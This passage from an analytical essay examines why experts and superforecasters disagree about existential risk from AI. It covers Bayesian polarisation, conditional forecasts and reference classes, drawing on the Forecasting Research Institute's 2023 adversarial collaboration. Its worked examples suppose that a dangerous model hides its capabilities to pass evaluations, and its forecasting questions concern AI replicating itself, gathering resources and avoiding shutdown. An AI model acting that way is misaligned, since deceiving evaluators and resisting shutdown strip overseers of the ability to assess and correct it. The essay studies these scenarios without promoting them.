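| Nora | 0.2 | 0.9 | 9% | 77% |
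| Ben | 0.95 | 0.9 | 31% | 18% |

Nora and Ben have read the same report, and nothing in the example requires them to care about different things. If a second, independent evaluation also came back clean, the gap between them would widen further, with Nora falling to 2% and Ben rising to 32%. Nielsen and Stewart give the general rule for this kind of polarisation, in which one person's credence rises, the other's falls and the gap widens. It happens exactly when the person who starts with the higher credence thinks the finding more probable if the claim is true than if it is false, and the other person thinks the reverse. If they start level, it happens when either one thinks the first and the other thinks the reverse.

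If a pass makes Ben more worried, a fail must make him less worried, and the last column of the table shows that on his figures it takes him down to 18%. He might accept this because a model that fails openly is probably bad at hiding. But if he would treat a pass as a sign of deception and a fail as proof of danger, he isn't following Bayes' rule, whatever likelihoods he uses. Many people who distrust evaluations probably hold the milder view that a pass is about equally likely whether or not the model is dangerous, which would leave them at 30%.

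Nora and Ben really disagree about whether a dangerous model would hide. Suppose they agree that a dangerous model always passes if it hides and passes 15% of the time if it doesn't. Nora's 20% chance that a dangerous model passes then implies a 6% chance that it would hide, and Ben's 95% implies a 94% chance. If earlier research on other models had brought both of them to 50% on whether it would hide, the clean evaluation would have left both with about a 21% chance that the model is dangerous.

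Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when a further question can have this effect. If two people agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, their beliefs must move in the same direction. Their beliefs can move in opposite directions if the evidence also depends on something else they disagree about. In one example, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and Bob thinks Jones is, so each becomes more confident in a different player.

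In a 1991 experiment, the psychologist Scott Plous gave supporters and opponents of nuclear power the same description of a real breakdown that ended without disaster. Supporters became surer that nuclear power is safe, and opponents became surer that it is unsafe. Jern and colleagues suggest that the supporters may have expected breakdowns and judged the technology by whether safety systems contained them, while the opponents may have taken any breakdown as a sign of danger. A similar difference may explain the opposed readings of the Hugging Face hack.

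People can polarise while reasoning like Bayesians, but that possibility doesn't show that they do reason this way. Jern and colleagues simulated thousands of pairs of Bayesians with randomly chosen beliefs, and between 5% and 12% of the pairs diverged, depending on the set-up. They also asked 417 people to diagnose a fictional patient from two contradictory test results. In one condition, the background information made one of the results look like an error, so a Bayesian would have become more certain of the original diagnosis. When the experimenters pointed out that the tests couldn't both be right, 43% of participants in this condition became more certain, compared with 22% in a control group. Without that prompt, the most common response was to become less certain. People seem to reason like Bayesians some of the time, so this is a serious explanation of a dispute but not the default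 one.

### Agreement about the data, disagreement about the world

Acemoglu and colleagues show why more testing might not settle what a clean evaluation means. In the standard model of learning, people know how often each kind of signal appears in each possible state of the world, so they can work out which state they are in from a long enough record. Acemoglu and colleagues instead assume that people are slightly unsure of those frequencies.

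Suppose Nora and Ben both start with a 30% probability that a model is dangerous, then watch it pass 99% of several thousand tests. They agree on its pass rate and make the same prediction for the next test. But Nora thinks a rate that high is 20 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one, while Ben thinks it is equally likely from either. Nora's probability of danger therefore falls to about 2%, and Ben's stays at 30%. Another million tests with the same pass rate wouldn't bring them closer, because they already agree on the pass rate and disagree about what it implies.

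Even a very small amount of uncertainty can be enough to cause lasting disagreement. However close people are to the standard model, Acemoglu and colleagues could construct a case in which each is almost sure of eventually learning the truth, and almost sure that the other will end up with substantially different beliefs. Whether this can happen depends on how likely people think large surprises in the pass rate are. If they think rates quickly become less likely the further they are from the expected one, as under a normal distribution, small uncertainty causes only small disagreement. But if they think extreme surprises are more likely than that, the disagreement can be large.

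In the same model, people can come close together for a long time and then separate as they begin to rely on finer details of the data. Convergence in a study after a few months may therefore be temporary.

Acemoglu and colleagues also explain why additional evidence can stop being persuasive. Radioactive residue at one site suggests that a country has a secret weapons programme, and residue at three sites looks like proof. If inspectors found it in every building in the country, they would suspect their instruments. A skeptic about AI risk can similarly doubt a test that finds dangerous behaviour in every model.

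### Trust in the source

The best-known experiment on polarisation is a 1979 study of the death penalty by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. Supporters and opponents read about two fictional studies, one finding that the death penalty deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Both groups became more convinced of their original view, which the experimenters attributed to biased processing of the evidence.

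Jern and colleagues offer an alternative based on distrust of experts. Alice thinks it 80% likely that the death penalty deters crime, and also 80% likely that most experts believe the opposite. Bob thinks deterrence only 20% likely and expects most experts to believe in it. Both assume that 90% of studies reach the right answer when the expert consensus is correct, but that when it is wrong, bias makes studies equally likely to come out either way. They then see two studies, one on each side. Both take this split as a sign that the consensus is wrong, and since each thinks the consensus is against them, each takes it as support. Alice's confidence in deterrence rises from 80% to 88%, and Bob's falls from 20% to 12%.

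Nobody knows whether the participants in 1979 reasoned this way, and Jern and colleagues claim only that the experiment can't rule it out. Their model also gets one detail wrong. Supporters of the death penalty who read the favourable study first became slightly more confident after reading the unfavourable one, but the model predicts they would become less confident.

In the AI dispute, skeptics can suspect safety researchers of having an agenda, as LeCun does, and pessimists can suspect companies that test their own products. If each side discounts the sources it distrusts, a mixed set of findings could leave both more confident. Trust also explains the argument over Toby Ord's book. If a superforecaster thinks Ord would have written much the same book in a world where the risks were small, the book isn't evidence about the risks, because it was equally likely to be written either way.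 An expert who thinks Ord would have noticed that the risks were small should take the book as evidence that they are not.

### Looking harder at surprising findings

So far Nora and Ben have given every finding the same attention, but real people don't. Kelly's *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* asks whether that makes them unreasonable. It starts with the dogmatist, who reasons that any evidence against a true belief must be misleading and so ignores it. This is irrational, because the dogmatist's final opinion depends on which piece of evidence happened to come first. But experiments suggest that people do nearly the opposite and pay *more* attention to evidence against their views. They are also better at spotting a fallacy when they disbelieve its conclusion.

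People who read the same two studies can come away with different evidence, because each searches the study they dislike for flaws and finds real ones. According to *Rational Polarization* (Dorst, 2023), Kelly considers this uneven scrutiny reasonable because people have limited time and surprising findings deserve more of it. But this defence works only for people who don't realise what they are doing, because anyone who knows they searched only one study for flaws should not be surprised to have found flaws only there.

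That limit matters for AI experts and superforecasters, many of whom know about confirmation bias, and Dorst tries to remove it. A standard Bayesian can't expect a piece of reading to move their credence in a particular direction, because someone who expects to be more worried tomorrow, for good reasons, should be more worried today. Yet people often make such predictions. Dorst expected to become more optimistic about the economic system by reading Steven Pinker and less optimistic by reading Thomas Piketty. The newcomers at the Harvard event could probably have guessed which way Nate Soares would move them. Standard Bayesian models can explain lasting disagreement, as Dorst notes in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, but they can't explain changes in belief that people predict.

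Dorst's explanation uses word puzzles, some of which have no solution. Suppose half the puzzles are solvable, and Nora solves half of those. When she finds a word, she knows the puzzle is solvable. When she fails, a standard Bayesian's confidence that it is solvable would drop from 50% to 33%, which exactly balances the chance of rising to 100%. But failure is hard to interpret, because she can't tell whether she has missed a word. Dorst argues that her confidence can therefore rationally fall by less, so that on average it rises. Searching a study for flaws has the same structure. Each search can be expected to make a person more accurate, but a long series of searches can move two people's beliefs apart in directions that both could have predicted.

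Dorst's defence requires giving up the standard assumption that rational people can always tell whether they have been rational. Dorst also accepts that someone choosing a lifelong policy would expect to be more accurate by scrutinising both sides equally. For anyone who keeps the standard assumption, knowingly checking only one side is still a bias. However, Dorst gives a plausible reason why long discussions fail. Two people may agree about each fact they discuss, but their overall opinions depend on far more facts than they can remember or have time to go through.

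### Are these disagreements honest?

The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson think most real disagreements can't be excused in these ways. In a passage from *Are Disagreements Honest?* that Econlib quotes, they point out that a person's opinion is a powerful summary of what that person knows. Someone who learns that a well-informed person disagrees with them should therefore move towards that person's view, even without hearing the reasons. People seldom move far. Cowen and Hanson say this is because people assume they reason better than others, while criticising the same assumption in their opponents. They conclude that most disagreement is in that sense dishonest, usually through self-deception rather than lying. They advise people to look for signs of self-deception and be warier of their own judgment, advice repeated in Times and Seasons' *Agreeing to Disagree* (2006).

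Cowen and Hanson's charge of self-deception is somewhat plausible for the tournament's participants, who saw each other's forecasts and barely changed their own. But each group had a reason to trust itself more than the other. Superforecasters had a record of accurate predictions, and AI experts knew more about AI. Neither reason is obviously self-deception, though neither shows which group is better at forecasting the year 2100. If Cowen and Hanson are right, the participants were overconfident, and overconfidence can sustain disagreement even among people with the same values.

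### Telling these routes from differences in values

All these routes lead to different credences, so none of them explains why people with equal credences would want different policies. The threshold form of the values explanation can explain this, provided those people also agree about what the policies would achieve. Motivated reasoning, by contrast, is hard to distinguish from honest disagreement, and a before-and-after survey is not enough to do it.

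Researchers could ask for likelihoods before a result is known. Ben would have to state how probable a pass is if the model is dangerous and if it is safe, and accept what those figures imply if the model fails. If he later changes them to suit the result, he is protecting a conclusion. Researchers could then study whether models can hide dangerous abilities, for instance by training one to do so and checking whether standard evaluations detect it. If Nora and Ben differ only about hiding, a clear answer should bring them to agree. *Rational Irrationality*, a study of beliefs about climate change, shows how to look for such questions statistically, by fitting Bayesian models to experimental data to identify what contributes to polarisation.

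Researchers could test for distrust by showing people the same finding with and without its author's name. They could test for selective scrutiny by making people examine both sides equally. Dorst cites experiments in which this reduced bias, while telling people to be accurate or unbiased did not. Researchers could also study people whose hopes and expectations conflict, such as pessimists who would love to be wrong. These pessimists will look for flaws in reassuring studies if they check surprising findings hardest, and in alarming studies if they check unwelcome findings hardest.

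The most direct test changes the stakes and keeps the evidence fixed. Researchers could tell half of a group that a high risk estimate would lead to a ban on advanced AI, and the other half that it would lead to more research funding. A Bayesian's credence would not depend on which of these they were told. If the reported credences differ between the halves, people's policy preferences are affecting either what they believe or what they are willing to say.

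If two people have different priors but agree about what the evidence means, each piece of news, good or bad, should change both their odds by the same factor. If Ben updates a lot on bad news and hardly at all on good news of equal strength, a different prior can't be the whole explanation. But this test can detect only motivated reasoning that is still going on, so Ben may pass it by updating perfectly now, even if his values shaped his prior years ago.

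## The 2023 adversarial collaboration: do conditional forecasts agree?

If two people disagree about AI risk only because they expect different events, they should agree once both suppose that the same events happen. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this in an adversarial collaboration between 11 people worried about AI and 11 who were much less worried. The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's view of the risk, and to forecast the risk supposing that the event in each question happened. Rosenberg and colleagues reported the results in 2024 and published them in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

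### Eight weeks of argument

The skeptics had all taken part in the 2022 tournament, where they put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and gave good reasons for their forecasts. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The organisers looked for the concerned group first by asking staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and then by searching more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalists who knew the subject. They expected each recruit to put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe above 10%.

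The new study was less open than the tournament to the complaints that participants hardly engaged with one another and that few of the experts could make a strong case for AI risk. The median skeptic worked on it for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group, usually with a moderator. The skeptics also read a series of essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky, and most attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on the subject. If they were skeptical because they hadn't heard the arguments, their forecasts of the risk should have risen.

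Everyone forecast the probability of the same event, an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse in which the world's population stays below 1 million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. Over the eight weeks, the skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. At the end, the lowest forecast in the concerned group was 2.4%, still above the skeptics' highest, 2%.

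The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, one had shifted some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover, and one gave no reason. Among the skeptics, four lowered their forecasts and five raised them, not counting one whose recorded increase corrected a typing error.

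The strict definition accounts for some of the distance between the groups. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, and who largely shared the concerned group's outlook, thought extremely bad outcomes perhaps five times as likely as extinction. The organisers also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median skeptic gave this 1%, ten times their figure for existential catastrophe, but the median concerned participant gave 32%, so the groups still differed by a factor of 32.

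### Two ways to disagree about a total

Call the catastrophe U and a possible crux C. Write P(U|C) for the probability of U on the supposition that C happens, and ¬C for C not happening. Anyone whose forecasts are consistent must satisfy

P(U) = P(U|C) × P(C) + P(U|¬C) × P(¬C).

Two people can therefore arrive at different totals because they disagree about how likely C is or because they disagree about what would follow from it. Three invented forecasters show the difference. (They are A, B and D, since C is taken.)

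| Forecaster | Chance of C | Catastrophe if C happens | Catastrophe if it doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 10% | 26% |
| B | 10% | 50% | 10% | 14% |
| D | 40% | 5% | 1% | 2.6% |

A and B differ only over how likely C is, like the two people in the earlier example about the pace of AI progress. They are 12 points apart now, but they will agree once they know whether C happened.

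A and D are 23.4 points apart, although both give C a 40% chance. If C happens, the gap will grow to 45 points, and if it doesn't, the gap will shrink to 9. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, the average gap is still 23.4 points, so learning whether C happens will not, on average, bring them closer together.

Most real pairs differ in both ways, and their gap splits into two parts:

gap = (difference in P(C)) × (average effect of C) + (average difference in conditionals).

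The effect of C is how much a person's forecast changes between C not happening and C happening, averaged over the two people. The last term is the weighted average of the pair's differences in P(U|C) and P(U|¬C), with the midpoint of their two values of P(C) as the weight on the first difference. For B and D, the conditionals contribute 18 points to the gap and the chance of C contributes minus 6.6, because D has the lower total but thinks C more likely. If both adopted the midpoint for P(C) and kept their conditional forecasts, the gap between them would grow from 11.4 points to 18.

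### What the groups said would follow

The organisers asked participants about 33 possible cruxes, with about ten minutes for each, and gave four questions about an hour each. The table shows some of the medians. Alignment, in the fourth row, is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

| Event (by 2030 unless stated) | Chance of event, concerned | Chance of event, skeptics | Catastrophe if it happens, concerned | Catastrophe if it happens, skeptics |
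|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds that AI models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 5% | 0.25% | 17% | 1.3% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other, for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Researchers find a solution to alignment that works in principle | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
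| World output grows by more than 15% in a single year (by 2070) | 43% | 2% | 26% | 0.5% |

The groups often disagreed about how likely an event was, as A and B do. They also disagreed about its consequences, so much that on every question the concerned group's median probability of catastrophe is at least 13 times the skeptical group's, whether or not the event happens. The alignment question is almost exactly like the case of A and D, since both groups gave the event a 5% chance.

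On the evaluator question, the median concerned forecast is 22.78% if no evaluator reports such a finding, and the median skeptical forecast is 0.10%. If each group's medians are treated as one person's forecasts, the gap between the two people is about 23 points. Their different views of how likely the finding is account for roughly 0.4 of those points, and their different conditional forecasts account for the rest. This calculation is rough because the medians for different questions can come from different participants, but no reasonable adjustment would reverse the result.

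### How much an answer is worth

An event that would completely change someone's mind is a poor crux if it will almost certainly never happen, so Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by two measures that account for each event's probability.

Value of information (VOI) is how far a person expects the answer to a question to move their own forecast. Suppose Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks it 35% likely that AI will replicate itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If that happens she will go up to 28%, and if it doesn't she will go down to 15.7%. The measure scores a move from an old forecast p to a new forecast q as

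q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

with logarithms to base 10. Alice's rise scores 0.0080 and her fall 0.0027. Weighting these by 35% and 65% gives a VOI of 0.0045.

The best possible question for Alice would be whether AI causes the catastrophe. The answer would move her forecast to 0% or 100%, and the question has a VOI of 0.217. Her own question has about 2% of that VOI. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute, Eve's forecast is 3% and would stay there whether or not a cyberattack killed or injured at least 100 people by 2030. That question has a VOI of zero for Eve, however likely the attack is.

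The logarithms measure relative changes in risk. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the risk, while a rise from 15% to 18% increases it by only a fifth. In percentage points, almost any change in a skeptic's forecast would look negligible.

Value of discrimination (VOD) is how far the answer is expected to narrow or widen the gap between two people. Take Blake and Yael, the aliases of a skeptic at 0.20% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, who are 22.7 points apart. On the evaluator question their forecasts were:

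| | Chance of the finding | Catastrophe if the evaluator finds it | Catastrophe if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

Blake and Yael would be about 30 points apart if there were a finding and about 19 points apart if there were not. The measure weights these two outcomes using the geometric mean of their odds on a finding, which gives a probability of 22%. A plain weighted average then gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic measure here too. It shows the disagreement shrinking by 5.35%, which they translate into a fall from 22.7 points to about 21.5.

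The evaluator question was the best shared crux that resolves by 2030. The organisers compared every skeptic with every concerned participant, for a total of 121 pairs. The quick or hour-long version of this question narrowed the gap most for 49 pairs, and no other question came first for more than seven.

Most of the expected convergence comes from the case in which nothing is found, which would leave the concerned group a little less worried after several more years of AI progress. A finding would raise the median skeptic's forecast tenfold, to 1%, but the median skeptic gave a finding only a 1% chance. For Blake and Yael, a finding would widen the gap between their forecasts in percentage points.

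### Could a better question have closed the gap?

The best shared crux was expected to remove about a twentieth of the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that a much stronger one was never likely, because people who had one would already disagree less. That doesn't follow, because people can share a strong crux and still disagree widely. Rosenberg and colleagues describe an imaginary pair, one who puts the risk at 1% and another who puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't, but the first gives such growth a 1% chance and the second 44%. Finding out whether it happened would settle nearly all of their disagreement.

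If the gap is large, the skeptic must consider any strong crux very unlikely. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1%, but would raise it to 25% if some event happened, can't give that event more than a 0.4% chance, because 0.4% of 25% is 0.1%. The median skeptic gave the evaluator's finding a 1% chance, which was too high for that question to close the whole gap.

The participants may also have missed better questions. They and the organisers thought of about 250 ideas, and the organisers also drew on a sister project in which experts built chains of linked questions. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) found in *Conditional Trees* that questions from that process were nine times as informative, measured by VOI, as popular questions from forecasting platforms, so the collaboration had already drawn on some of the better ones. But nobody asked for forecasts conditional on several events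 at once. A dangerous finding, a rogue AI and a failed government response might together move skeptics much further than any of them would alone.

### What each group wanted to know

The questions that mattered most to one group mattered little to the other. The concerned group focused on alignment research, dangerous capabilities and war between major powers. The skeptics cared more about whether anyone would develop technology capable of killing everyone, and whether AI would visibly seek power, for example by deliberately swinging a democratic election. Their focus fits one of their main arguments, that wiping out humanity is very hard even for something trying to do it.

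Some popular topics made no difference to the median person's forecast of extinction risk in either group. These included whether US economic growth averaged 4% a year to 2030, whether AI became a partisan issue, and whether the government made companies test their models before release. Arguing about these topics may therefore do little to resolve disagreements about extinction risk, although better-worded questions might have changed the forecasts.

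Each group's most informative question by 2030 was whether its own peers would change their minds. For the skeptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the probability of AI extinction at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, would say that their risk estimates had halved. If they did, the median concerned forecast would fall to 6%. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said it wouldn't affect their forecast at all.

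If these researchers changed their minds, the groups would therefore move closer together. But both groups thought this unlikely, and if it doesn't happen, the concerned participants will become more worried while the skeptics' views stay the same. For the median pair, this question was expected to widen the disagreement by about 10%, more than any other question.

The Forecasting Research Institute thinks people rely on peers because they take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign that surprising evidence has appeared, which it considers a better explanation than tribalism. Relying on peers in this way is reasonable, and which colleagues to trust is itself a factual question about whose judgment is good. But a crux of this kind only identifies whose opinion a participant would follow in 2030, not what would have changed that opinion.

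### Different conditionals are still beliefs about the world

If two groups suppose the same facts and still disagree, the cause need not be a difference in values, because P(U|C) is itself a forecast. Similarly, two doctors who agree that a patient has pneumonia can disagree about the chance of recovery even if they care equally about the patient.

The rest of the disagreement may be about another question of fact, as A and D illustrate. Given C, A puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% and D puts it at 5%. Suppose C is the evaluator's finding, and both accept that dangerous AI would have a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe if people failed to contain it and no chance if they succeeded. A must then think the chance of failure is five in six (5/6 × 60% = 50%), and D must think it is one in twelve (1/12 × 60% = 5%). They now disagree about whether people can contain the AI, not whether it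 is dangerous. If they also assumed the same answer to that question, their forecasts would match.

Each conditional forecast supposes one event in 2030 and leaves open nearly everything else that could happen by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the dispute to how soon AI will far surpass people at everything, how often it will develop dangerous goals, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Knowing the answer to any of the 2030 questions would not settle these disagreements.

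The groups may have imagined different events. If the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down, someone who expects dangerous AI may imagine it fighting off a government, while a skeptic may imagine a trivial incident that technically meets the wording. Their conditional forecasts then differ partly because they are about different events.

Participants reasoned about causes when asked how explosive economic growth would affect the risk of catastrophe. Ten thought that growth above 15% in a year would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Those who were reassured argued that an economy could grow that fast only if people had learned to control very capable AI. Others took such growth as a sign that dangerous AI was close. Both groups were split, but only two skeptics found the prospect reassuring, compared with six of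 the concerned participants, which is not what we would expect from simple wishful thinking.

None of this rules out motivated reasoning. A person who dislikes regulation, or who has built a career on warning about AI, could skew their estimate of P(U|C) as easily as P(U). The study didn't measure participants' values, so it can't separate such bias from honest disagreement about facts its conditions left open.

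A few remarks by skeptics do bear on the threshold form. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, since both were far too high. These two people seem to have decision thresholds at or below 1%, so they may differ from the concerned group in their forecasts but hardly at all in what they would do about the risk. Two comments are too few to show what the 11 skeptics thought, let alone skeptics in general.

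### A case where the conditionals agreed

Forecasters agreed much more closely about a smaller disaster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again, assuming that large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, had reached certain capabilities.

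| Supposition | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on orders of synthetic DNA and RNA | 0.4% |

The generalists gave similar answers about the effect of new capabilities. Both groups thought safeguards would undo most of the increase. The safeguards in the last row are measures to stop users from tricking a model into giving forbidden help, and a legal requirement that companies making genetic material screen their customers and orders.

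The participants were wrong about how soon the capability would arrive. Most expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Observation can correct this kind of mistake, since anyone who had accepted the conditional forecast had a reason to raise their estimate from 0.3% towards 1.5% as soon as the test result came in.

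Conditional forecasts may have agreed here and not in the collaboration for several reasons. An epidemic in 2028 is closer and much more familiar than the end of humanity, and the capabilities in the questions were a direct step towards it. The most important difference may be recruitment. Participants in the epidemic study were chosen for their expertise or their record, while those in the collaboration were chosen because they were far apart on AI risk. A study of biologists picked for their opposite views on engineered pandemics might well find that their conditional forecasts disagree.

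Economic forecasts from people chosen for their expertise are closer to the collaboration's results. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI specialists and others about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Among the experts, disagreement about each scenario's economic effects explained about a quarter of the total spread in forecasts of growth in 2050, while disagreement about the likelihood of rapid progress explained less than 1%. Most of the rest was individual experts' own uncertainty. Much of that quarter came from the slow and moderate scenarios, so some of it is probably ordinary disagreement about the economy. Still, people here too disagreed mainly about consequences, even though they weren't asked to imagine the end of the world.

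### How far to trust a conditional forecast

Participants answered two of the questions in both a ten-minute and an hour-long version, which provides a useful check on the numbers. On the evaluator question, the skeptics' median forecast of catastrophe, given a finding, was 0.25% in the short version and 1% in the long one. On the question about AI killing increasing numbers of people, the skeptics' median rose from 0.32% to 1.3% and the concerned group's fell from 37% to 17%, reducing the ratio between the two medians from about 116 to 13.

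The wording wasn't always identical, and a median can shift easily with so few participants. But changes this large suggest that the quick conditional forecasts were rough guesses. They also leave open the possibility that thinking harder about consequences brings people closer together, which would support the evidence explanation. The organisers have only the ten-minute answers for most questions.

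The forecasts that assume an event does *not* happen need similar care, because nobody gave them directly. The organisers calculated them from each person's overall forecast, their probability for the event, and their forecast if it happens, so a careless answer to any of the three affects the result.

Conditional forecasts are also easy to mistake for causal claims. A participant who says that risk is higher if governments pass strict AI laws might mean only that governments would pass them if AI had already become frightening. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most participants answered this way, taking into account everything the event would reveal. These forecasts therefore don't show which policies participants thought would reduce the risk.

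Conditional forecasts for 2100 are even harder to check than ordinary ones, because nobody can score them if the condition is never met.

AI systems can now produce conditional forecasts in bulk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) collects weekly forecasts from several leading models, including forecasts of how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes letting such forecasts trigger regulation. An outside agency would run forecasting models on AI companies' code and research notes to estimate, for instance, the chance of a biological disaster if a company released its next system.

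The evidence so far doesn't support relying on AI systems that heavily. They match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Some seemed not to understand the question. Experts whom Alexander consulted in November 2026 expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. These experts are preparing a proper benchmark.

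They also have a clever way to score forecasts about events that never happen. They use *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on, so they can score a forecast for every branch. This should show whether AI systems can tell if an event causes an outcome or is only a sign of it. But skill at forecasting a game may not carry over to forecasting human extinction, and a skeptic who distrusts alignment researchers has no obvious reason to defer to a model on that question either.

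### Minds rarely change in other adversarial collaborations

Adversarial collaborations don't usually change people's minds, so the lack of movement in 2023 is less informative than it would otherwise be. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 projects, most of them in psychology and economics. The scholars rarely gave up their original theory, though many came away with a subtler version of it. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". But another group found that one of its own choices in analysing the data had helped cause the contradiction.

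Even this record probably makes adversarial collaboration look more successful than it is, because everyone who replied to the survey came from a project that had led to a publication or was close to one, and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration took part. Philip Tetlock, who helped run the AI study, also co-authored the survey and has long advocated adversarial collaboration.

Isch and colleagues approached projects that included disputes about whether moving the eyes from side to side improves memory and how goal-setting affects performance. Few people have much at stake morally in either. If scholars hold on to their theories even in such disputes, the AI participants' failure to converge is weak evidence that values kept them from agreeing. The scholars could also design an experiment, run it and look at the result, whereas the 22 people in the AI study could only agree on what to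 watch for, and most of their questions resolve in 2030.

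## Starting points and standards of evidence: where values and evidence are hard to separate

The skeptical and concerned groups in the 2023 adversarial collaboration agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that AI will kill everyone, since humanity has been around for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group thought it was the claim that people will keep surviving alongside something smarter than themselves. Rosenberg and colleagues traced many of the arguments about AI to broader differences like this one, but say they don't know what causes those differences.

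Differences in starting assumptions and standards of evidence are hard to classify as either evidence or values. People bring their starting assumptions to the evidence about AI, so reading more of it may not change those assumptions. They also bring epistemic standards, rules about what counts as good evidence and how much is enough.

### Which past cases to start from

The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. They argued that new technology takes a long time to develop and spread, and that people respond to dangers along the way. The concerned group thought first of what happened to other species, such as the large mammals on most continents, after humans arrived. Each group had picked a different reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster treats as comparable to the present one.

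Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, estimated the chance of extinction that several reference classes imply for the first 50 years of superhuman AI:

| Reference class | Weighted average | Highest figure in the class |
|---|---|---|
| Species that face a new, much more intelligent species | 6.69% | 67% |
| Inventions that looked threatening | 3.94% | 6.33% |
| Other alleged threats to humanity, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0.0054% | 0.056% |

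Suppose that, before reading about AI, Ben starts from the species figure and Nora from the figure for other threats. Ben's odds of extinction are about 1 to 14 and Nora's about 1 to 18,600, so his are about 1,300 times hers. Studying AI together wouldn't change that ratio if they agreed on how strongly each finding counted for or against extinction. In the collaboration, the concerned group's odds of catastrophe were about 208 times the skeptics'. The choice of reference class alone could therefore produce a gap that wide, though the two sets of figures are only roughly comparable because they cover slightly different outcomes and periods.

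Forecasters can combine several reference classes, though, which makes a very low starting point harder to defend. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the species comparison is the right one, and otherwise relies on the other threats, starts at about 0.7%. To start at 0.12%, the skeptics' final forecast, they must give the species comparison less than a 2% chance. A concerned participant with the alias Wesley similarly wrote that the variety of reference classes should cast doubt on extremely confident starting points. A skeptic can reply that 6.69% is too high a figure for the species comparison. Using the geometric mean, an average less affected by a few large values, lowers it to 0.52%, and a starting point of 0.12% is then compatible with a 22% chance that the comparison is right.

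Even counting the past cases takes judgment. No invention has yet wiped out humanity, and Freitas-Groff's formula uses that record to estimate the risk from the next one as 0.5/(n + 1), where n is the number of past inventions. Ten inventions give 4.5% and 100 give 0.5%, so the estimate depends on choices such as whether all nuclear weapons count as one invention or several. Freitas-Groff counted both individual inventions and broad categories, and got results from 0.61% to 6.33%.

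Hans Reichenbach described this difficulty in 1949, observing that one event belongs to many reference classes, which give it different probabilities (quoted in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, 2026). According to *Reviving Frequentism* (2021), Alan Hájek argues that basically every interpretation of probability faces some version of the problem, and that the practical question of which class to use will always remain. *A Unifying Perspective* denies that this is really a problem, because it holds that people construct probabilities rather than discover them. That may resolve the philosophical puzzle, but it doesn't help Ben and Nora choose a reference class.

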